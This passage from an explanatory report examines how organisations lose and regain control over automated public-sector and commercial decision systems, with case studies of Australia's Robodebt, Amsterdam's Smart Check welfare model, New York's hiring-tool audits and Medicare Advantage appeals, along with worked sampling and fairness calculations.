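Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

Supposed debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850

With the 10% penalty the department could add, the demand comes to $6,435, though she owes nothing. She and her employer have both supplied correct figures. If the employer had also given the dates of the job, the system would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to state the period more precisely than the financial year, as the Royal Commission into the scheme explains in an overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

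Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose someone on benefits all year earns $2,600 in a single fortnight and does not report it. Under the same rule, they should repay that fortnight's $500. Averaged over the year, the income is only $100 a fortnight, so the system finds no debt.

Many people's earnings were unsuitable for averaging. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, almost nobody with an income earned exactly the same amount throughout, and many people received benefits for only part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

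#### The removal of human checks

The department was comparing its records with tax data long before Robodebt. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 with the highest risk. An officer treated a discrepancy only as a reason to ask questions, and looked through the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details of the payments.

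Under Robodebt, a mismatch between a person's income records became proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise. Australia's Department of Human Services stopped requesting information from employers and planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, 39 times the earlier number. People had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The first letters did not include a telephone number for the compliance team.

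In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The Royal Commission concluded from those figures that 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

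The errors came from limited evidence as well as from automation. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and they also relied on the tax data if a person did not respond. Officers in earlier years had prevented errors because they could obtain better evidence, whereas someone with only the annual figure could do little more than repeat the calculation. A whistleblower also said that the department did not allow staff to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

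#### How the scheme ended

Glenn was satisfied in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. This means that the system calculated correctly from its inputs, but those inputs may not have shown what people had earned in a given fortnight. Glenn also corrected a common claim that the system had an error rate of 20%. The 20% figure was the share of cases in which the department raised no debt after contact with the person. It does not measure the accuracy of debts raised against people who never replied.

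The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

The Royal Commission reached the same view of the law in 2023 and found that the results were often inaccurate. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and described the distress of people who received false debts, some of whom died by suicide. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the removal of the human element was "a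 key factor in the harm it did".

### One change affects every later case

The main strength of control at the data stage is that one decision can affect many cases. When the Australian government decided to stop raising debts solely from averaged income, it removed the fault from all later cases. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 39 years to examine individually the interventions planned for 2016–17.

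Correcting case records helps more people when staff fix the rule that produced an error, rather than a single entry. An officer who adds the dates of one woman's job removes her false debt, but the department can prevent the same error for everybody by requiring dates from every employer before it calculates anything. A complaint about one record is therefore worth tracing to its source, even after staff have settled it.

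A mistake in an automated system can affect everyone the system reaches. In September 2016, the department went from a limited release of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. At that rate, every four weeks that a fault went unnoticed exposed another 80,000 people to it. A trial limits this danger only if someone studies the results before the system expands. The Royal Commission found that the department had not properly evaluated its pilot or the manual version before the full launch.

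### How organisations lose control of their data

Governments sometimes treat choices about data as purely technical. Butler cites Michael Veale and Irina Brass's observation that ministers and civil servants do not specify the data sources or training parameters of algorithmic systems. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) found that even the decision to use such a system often comes from the lower levels of an administration. For example, Durham Constabulary in England developed its own model for predictive policing, and American counties adopted a patchwork of different tools in criminal justice. Local staff may know their records better than a ministry does, but they may lack the time or expertise for decisions that can affect many people.

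Butler argues that senior officials should make the important design choices themselves. They cannot review thousands of individual decisions, but the number of design choices is much more manageable. This seems realistic for at least some of those choices. For example, a hospital director needs no training in statistics to ask whether a programme for sick people should select those whose care is expensive.

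Buying a system makes such questions harder to act on. The hospital in the American study could decide what to do with patients above a given score, but the manufacturer had chosen the target. An independent comparison would not have helped the buyer much, because the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, which was the wrong target. The manufacturer cooperated with the researchers, who acknowledge that other companies might not.

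Organisations can also lose sight of what data mean when they reuse them for a new purpose. An annual income total is enough to work out a person's tax, but a fortnightly benefit requires more detail. Insurance claims show what insurers paid and measure illness only indirectly. In Australia, the department that reused tax data also did not fully inform the tax office, which had supplied them. A tax official told the Royal Commission that the tax office had taken no specific steps to check that every use of its data was lawful under social security law. The Royal Commission saw a serious question about whether the tax office had been entitled to supply the data for this scheme.

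Responsibility for Robodebt was spread across the tax office, two departments and the Cabinet, and the people who understood what was wrong with the scheme lacked the power to stop it. The employers who supplied the figures had no part in deciding how to use them. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging income might be unlawful. The Cabinet approved the scheme without learning about this method, because the proposal it received in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change. Frontline staff later reported problems, but briefings to the minister did not include their concerns.

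Better coordination would have solved only part of the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. It found that this manager and the official who misled the Ombudsman had engaged in corrupt conduct, but made no such finding against the other four people it investigated. Someone in charge of the whole chain could still have been deceived, although complete records would have made this harder.

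The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document every step of their data-matching programmes and record the assumptions and data sources behind the savings they expected. It also recommended legal advice covering the whole data exchange process, and a way for frontline staff to give feedback to which managers would have to respond. These measures would make faults easier to find, but someone also needs the authority to stop the system when a fault is found.

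### What clean data cannot settle

The American health algorithm used good data on costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. More complete billing records would have helped the developer predict costs more precisely, but they would not have repaired the algorithm, because its target would have stayed the same.

Counting chronic conditions has drawbacks too. A patient with one severe illness may need more help than another with four mild ones. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones a care programme helps most, although health systems commonly assume they are. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as a much harder problem than prediction. Before they start, somebody has to decide whether the programme's main purpose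 is to save money, serve the sickest or do the most good per place. Analysts can inform that decision by showing how each option affects different groups, as in the comparison of three targets, but they cannot settle it by analysis alone.

In Robodebt, that choice was already set by law. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which could not be worked out from an annual total, even an accurate one.

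Sometimes no suitable data exist, which Haeri and colleagues give as a possible reason not to use an algorithm at all. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. According to Butler, it relied on each school's past results and lowered 39% of the grades. Small classes were exempt, which favoured fee-paying schools, and the adjusted grades were reversed after a public outcry. Ofqual could have treated small classes differently or collected more years of results, but it still could not have known how a particular pupil would have done in the cancelled exams.

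## Evaluating outputs across many cases

Outside researchers found the racial disparity in the American health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' medical records. Most work at the evaluation stage similarly involves gathering the outputs from many cases, comparing them with the right answers and looking for a pattern that would not be visible in a single file.

### Steps in an evaluation

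An evaluator first chooses a measure. An agency that uses a model to select benefit claims for investigation could measure how often investigators find nothing wrong, how many incorrect claims the model misses, or whether wrongful investigations fall more heavily on one group. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) lists six measures for bias alone in hiring tools. "Disparate impact" is the selection rate of one group divided by that of another. "Equal opportunity difference" compares the shares of suitable applicants that the tool selects from each group. An employer can calculate disparate impact from its own records, but to calculate equal opportunity difference it also has to find out which applicants were suitable.

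Next, the agency draws a sample of cases and asks someone to establish the right answer in each, preferably without seeing the model's output, which might sway them. This person also needs to know what data the model received. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who run a system do not think to record relevant parts of the process. If staff overwrite a claimant's old address, for example, nobody can later tell whether the model received the wrong address or misused the right one.

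The agency then compares the results for different groups against a limit. Kazim and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard set in advance, including accuracy thresholds and measures of bias. Otherwise an organisation can look at its results first and pick a limit that those results meet. A common limit in American employment is the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If a tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the women's *impact ratio* is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

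Finally, someone has to act when a result exceeds the limit. The agency might change the model's threshold, retrain it, reopen past cases or switch it off. It is better to decide beforehand who may do this, because many people may want to keep the system running by the time the results arrive.

### How many cases to examine

If a fault affects a share p of all cases, a randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − p. The chance of finding at least one example among n cases is therefore:

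1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one example. An agency that finds none can be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of cases, but it cannot conclude that the fault is absent. A fault that affects 0.2% of cases has only a 45% chance of appearing in the sample, yet it would affect 200 people a year among 100,000 claims.

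The formula holds only if the examiner recognises the fault every time they see it. If the examiner notices it only half the time, the chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases falls from 95% to 78%.

A random sample is a poor way to find faults that affect small groups. In an invented example, people with irregular earnings make up 1% of claimants, and a single fault causes the model to get 20% of their claims wrong. The fault affects 0.2% of all claims. A random sample of 300 would contain about three people from the group, and the agency would need about 1,500 random cases for a 95% chance of finding the fault. It would need only 14 if it sampled only from that group.

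An agency can target a sample at a particular group only if somebody already suspects a fault affecting that group and the records show who belongs to it. The agency can therefore use a random sample to look for faults that nobody has thought of, and add targeted samples for groups too small to show up in the random one.

A single error does not establish a pattern. In the earlier example of a system with a 5% error rate, a random sample of 300 cases would contain about 15 errors, nine of them with the same cause. The examiner would still have to notice what those nine have in common.

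### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes no record shows whether a model's output was correct. Suppose a lender's model scores 1,000 applicants and the lender approves 600 of them. A year later, the lender knows which of those 600 have kept up their payments, but not whether the other 400 would have.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 540 | Unknown |
| Defaulted | 60 | Unknown |
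| Total | 600 | 400 |

The lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels. It knows that 90% of its approvals turned out well, but not how many of its 400 refusals were mistakes. If the refused applicants would have defaulted no more often than the approved ones, it turned away 360 good customers and the model is useless. If 60% of them would have defaulted, it turned away 160. Courts face the same problem with bail, because a judge learns whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a detained one would have.

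The lender can calculate limits on the share of good customers among all applicants without assuming anything. The share is 54% if none of the 400 would have repaid and 94% if all of them would have, a range too wide for most purposes.

Approving a few refused applicants at random would narrow the uncertainty about how many would have defaulted. If the lender approves 50 of the 400 refused applicants and 15 default, it can estimate a default rate of 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. This assumes that the 50 receive the same terms as everyone else and that staff do not quietly drop the ones who look worst. The method is expensive for a lender, and a court that used it could release dangerous people. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can do something similar with smaller drawbacks when it sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests, since this mainly takes staff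 time and delays some claimants.

A lender unwilling to take the risk could instead use approved applicants with similar records to estimate how the refused applicants would have behaved. It then has to assume that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the decision. If loan officers refused people whose documents looked forged but recorded only their income, the estimate will overstate how reliable the refused applicants are.

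Another method, called contraction, uses differences in strictness between officials. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, while a strict colleague approves 600 of another 1,000, of whom 48 default. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 approvals, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 300 that the model rates as riskiest. If 36 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The comparison is fair only if the lender assigned applicants to the two officers at random. It also cannot test the model on the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused.

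### Feedback loops and drift

Missing outcomes do more harm when an organisation uses the outcomes it does have to choose which cases to check next. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are wrong in each of two districts. An agency makes 100 checks a year, 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and finds three wrong claims in the north and two in the south. It concludes that the north has the bigger problem and moves to 80 checks there and 20 in the south. The next year it finds four wrong claims in the north and one in the south. The wider gap seems to support the agency's decision, but it results from the change in checks, since the error rate is still 5% in both districts.

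An analyst could break this loop by dividing the number of wrong claims by the number of checks, which gives 5% in both districts. Random checks would also help. Neither remedy works if investigators judge the same paperwork more harshly in the north, because the labels are then wrong.

A model's performance can also deteriorate through *drift*, a change over time in the cases it receives or in how their characteristics relate to the outcome. If a new kind of self-employment spreads, the agency can quickly see that claims no longer resemble the training data. But if fraudsters learn which answers draw scrutiny, the claims may look the same as before, and the agency will discover the change only when investigators have settled enough cases. Someone therefore has to monitor the model for drift after launch, as a clinical safety officer does for a scan-reading tool in an example from Gaube and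 colleagues.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam gave journalists access to its welfare model, Smart Check, and to figures on its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the project from the first design in 2019. Caseworkers read every application for welfare and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to select the applications instead of caseworkers, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

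The developers left gender, nationality and age out of the model, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model calculated a risk score from details such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations, a clear case of selective labels, since the data covered only people who had been investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that its labels involved subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more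 mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud.

#### Four measures, two answers

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the original model. They disagree about which group the model treated worse.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
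| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken.

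The disagreement arises because the groups had different shares of applications worth investigating, 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants if one works backwards from the table. Let b be that share, d the false discovery rate and c the share of those applications that the model catches. Then:

False positive rate = b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d) × c

The false positive rate is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants. If developers made d and c equal for both groups, the different values of b would still produce different false positive rates, unless the model made no false accusations. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept. That choice is harder because b depends on the investigators' labels, which may be biased.

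Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that the burden of wrongful investigation would fall evenly on different groups. This choice is defensible because an investigation can harm people even if it clears them.

#### Correcting the model

In May 2022, the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

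The team then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to the other non-Western applicants, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files are labelled as worth investigating. If each of those counts as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the model learns as if the group were split 50 to 50.

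After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap widened between full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate, and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the model could still discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. The sampling problem applies here too, because combining groups leaves fewer cases in which to find a fault.

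#### The pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot from June to August 2023, somewhat later than the Municipality of Amsterdam does. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one.

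Part of the gap between women and men could be due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both alike. If it wrongly flagged three times as many women and men, a gap at least as large as the resulting one would arise only about 0.5% of the time. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

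The excess of investigations could arise if few applications are worth investigating. Suppose that only 70 of 1,000 are, and that the model catches 44% of those and wrongly flags 26% of the rest, as it did with Dutch applicants in the table. It would make 31 correct flags and 242 wrong ones, so almost nine in ten flags would be mistakes, compared with four in ten in the table. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected the excess by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

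According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. In that case, the city would have had no simultaneous comparison. The detailed figures deserve more weight than the favourable summary on the city's project page, although they also came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

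#### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning and others had wanted roughly another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the project 20 months earlier. It argued that checking everybody by algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded to its criticism by using fewer variables and dropping age, but the council had no power to stop the pilot.

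Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had shown that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Stopping the model made sense, because it found no more errors than the caseworkers did and led to more investigations. But the evaluation had shown problems with both methods, and the city acted only on those with the model.

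### New York City's hiring audits

Amsterdam evaluated its model voluntarily, but New York City requires employers to have theirs checked. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 allows an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the results is public. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

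Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Companies without a published audit have not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. The evidence that some employers neglected the annual deadline is stronger, since the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

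The published audits often contain little information about how a particular employer uses a tool. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish results that include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some audits used randomly generated scores. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could pass this test and still exclude a group almost entirely.

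The law also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiians and American Indians from the results. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and these gaps can change the ratio. Suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and half of those in the most selected group, for an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belong to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

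With this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants of unknown background had the same make-up as the others, 28% would be. Without adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so a ratio below 0.8 has no automatic consequence.

#### The official review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the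 city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

The department also relied on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports a recommendation that the department find out why people rarely complain. One reason may be that a rejected applicant cannot see how the tool treated other applicants.

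Before the review appeared, the department's then head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). When Gerchick and colleagues published their study that month, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. This could lead to stricter enforcement, but agencies do not always keep the promises they make after an audit. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) covers a separate state report from August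 2026, which found that the city had only partially carried out 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI.

Some evaluations lead to change. Amsterdam ended its pilot, DWP decided to retrain its model, and the manufacturer of the health algorithm worked with its critics on a better target. In each case, the people who could change the system took part in the evaluation or cooperated with it. These are only a few well-documented cases and may not be typical.

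### How organisations lose control at this stage

The reliability of an evaluation depends on the correct answers used to check the outputs, and sometimes there are none. When exams in England were cancelled in 2020, there were no exam results to compare with the grades from the algorithm used by the regulator, Ofqual. Ofqual could test the algorithm on earlier years, but this could show only how well it would have worked when exams took place.

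Even with good outcome data, a system's builder may choose a measure that makes the system look good. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that produce the best-looking results. They also found an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure. An employer can publish such an audit on its website but learns little from it about its hiring.

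Results can also come too late. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, waits six months for outcomes and needs three more to analyse them, it will have decided 75,000 claims before it sees the first results. Successful appeals may give an earlier warning, but only about the people who appeal.

Evaluators may also be unable to stop a system, or even to see it in time. In April 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two independent experts. They did not take part because Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish its model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual published the full technical details on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. The government abandoned the calculated grades four days later, but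 by then universities had used them to allocate places.

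## Appeals and complaints as a check on decisions already made

In Amsterdam and New York, evaluators examined many outputs and looked for patterns. An appeal evaluates a single decision, and the person affected starts it. That person often knows something that is missing from the system's data and that an analyst doesn't know, such as the date a job ended. A complaint is broader, since it may concern a delay or the way an organisation uses a system, and the person making it need not ask for a new decision.

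### From notice to remedy

Suppose an agency's system counts a woman's wages twice because her employer uses two names, and the agency refuses her a benefit. To appeal, she needs notice of the refusal, with instructions for disputing it. She also needs the reason for the refusal (that her income is too high) and access to the record, where she can see that one job appears twice. Someone with the power to change the result then has to re-examine the case, including the record, because repeating the calculation on the same record will give the same answer.

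If she wins, the agency should pay what it owes her and correct the record, or the system may refuse her again next month. The reviewer should also report the cause to the people who run the system, so they can look for other double entries.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways this process breaks down: people get no reasons, get reasons without evidence, have no forum, have a forum without clear standards, or win a challenge that changes nothing. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on the lack of reasons. To address missing evidence, Stewart proposes a right to rerun a system with different inputs. The woman could enter her wages once and see whether she is still refused, and the agency would not have to disclose how its model works.

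Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart acknowledges that challengers with strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain evidence, so these figures do not show that access to evidence causes success. One researcher coded all the cases, and the sample may miss ordinary administrative appeals. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence but lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

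An explanation may not help with an appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability narrowly, as information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. If a lender tells an applicant that another $200 a month would have secured the loan, this may help with the next application, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong.

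*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) discusses three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The system may have used a wrong value, other evidence may override its output, or equally good models may give different results for the case. The woman could find a wrong value herself if she had access to her record, but she could hardly discover that another model would have approved her unless the agency tested one.

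The reviewer's powers matter too. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws on administrative law to distinguish merits review, which covers whether the decision was right on the facts, law and policy, from judicial review, which is limited to whether the process was lawful. The woman needs merits review because an agency can follow a lawful procedure and still count her wages twice.

### What happened to 4.1 million denials

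Medicare is the American public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. Many members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover for a fixed payment per patient. Some treatments require the insurer's approval in advance, which is called prior authorization. The 2024 figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and those marked "about" are calculated from its percentages.

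| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials that patients or their doctors appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Appeals that overturned the denial in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials that nobody appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

These figures cover all denials, not only algorithmic ones. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data do not show which denials it influenced, or even which treatments the insurers denied.

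The figure of about 80% may not hold for all denials, because people do not appeal at random. A doctor who thinks the insurer has overlooked a document is more likely to appeal than one who expected the denial, so wrong denials may be more common among those appealed than among denials overall. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every unsuccessful one was rightly rejected, the error rate among all denials is:

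ar + (1 − a)u = 0.093 + 0.885u

The appeal figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 9%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were.

Finding u requires examining denials that nobody appealed. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department did this for 15 of the largest insurers. The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and excluded some ineligible cases. Coding experts checked the rest against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the medical records where necessary.

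The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the rules. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of those appeals. The reversal rate was about six times the inspectors' estimated error rate.

Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about three of every 13 denials that were wrong by the inspectors' standard. These reversals made up 3% of all denials. The insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the main weakness was that so few people appealed.

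A reversal does not always prove that the first decision was wrong, either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the file it had, although the patient still had to wait.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal system works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to large insurers, so it is not evidence of a fall from 80.7%. In Medicare Advantage, but not in the other two markets, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically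 to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to examine appeals more carefully.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

People may also value human involvement because it makes a process feel fairer. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this with a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, to find out what mattered to them, and then ran an online experiment in which 223 people each read one of eight versions of a story about such a system.

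In some versions, the AI assessed a reported property and the owner received a warning letter based on its output alone. In others, the AI flagged the property and a civil servant decided whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the AI calculated a probability or applied fixed rules, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

Participants rated the combination of AI and civil servant as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. Average benevolence ratings were still negative, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. An unplanned analysis found that integrity ratings were also higher with the civil servant. The type of model and the source of the data had no significant effect on integrity by themselves.

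Participants also rated the process with the civil servant as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of ability and integrity seemed to account for this difference. But they rated these qualities and fairness in the same session, so the experiment cannot show that one judgment caused the other.

Some earlier studies found no difference in perceived fairness between automated decisions and those with human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is because the humans involved in those decisions mostly supervised the machine, whereas in their own study the civil servant made the decision. Their case was hypothetical, and they asked participants to judge it from the property owner's position. All participants lived in the Global North, so people elsewhere may see it differently.

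The civil servant in the story acts before the letter goes out, so this is control at the final-decision stage, not an appeal. However, Yurrita and colleagues suggest that a better appeal process may do little for people who already consider the decision-maker incapable.

The experiment measured perceived fairness, not how many errors the civil servant would correct. An appeals office could listen patiently to everyone and still uphold every wrong refusal, or it could correct many errors without making anyone feel heard. An organisation that wants to know how well its appeals work therefore has to ask people how it treated them and, separately, have someone independent check whether the results were right.

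### Repairing one case or finding the fault

Suppose a fault in a benefits system causes it to wrongly refuse 1,000 people in a year, and 100 of them appeal. If 20 officers share these appeals equally, each sees five among many others. Each officer may decide all five correctly without noticing that the errors had a common cause. If the officers record why they reversed each decision and someone counts the reasons, the same cause will appear up to 100 times.

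A single appeal can also reveal a fault in the system if the reviewer investigates what caused the error. In one case from the inspector general's 2022 report, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because its system found no prior authorization for the date of treatment. The provider sent a screenshot of the authorization, and the insurer discovered that its system had misread the authorized dates. It then paid the claim and updated the system.

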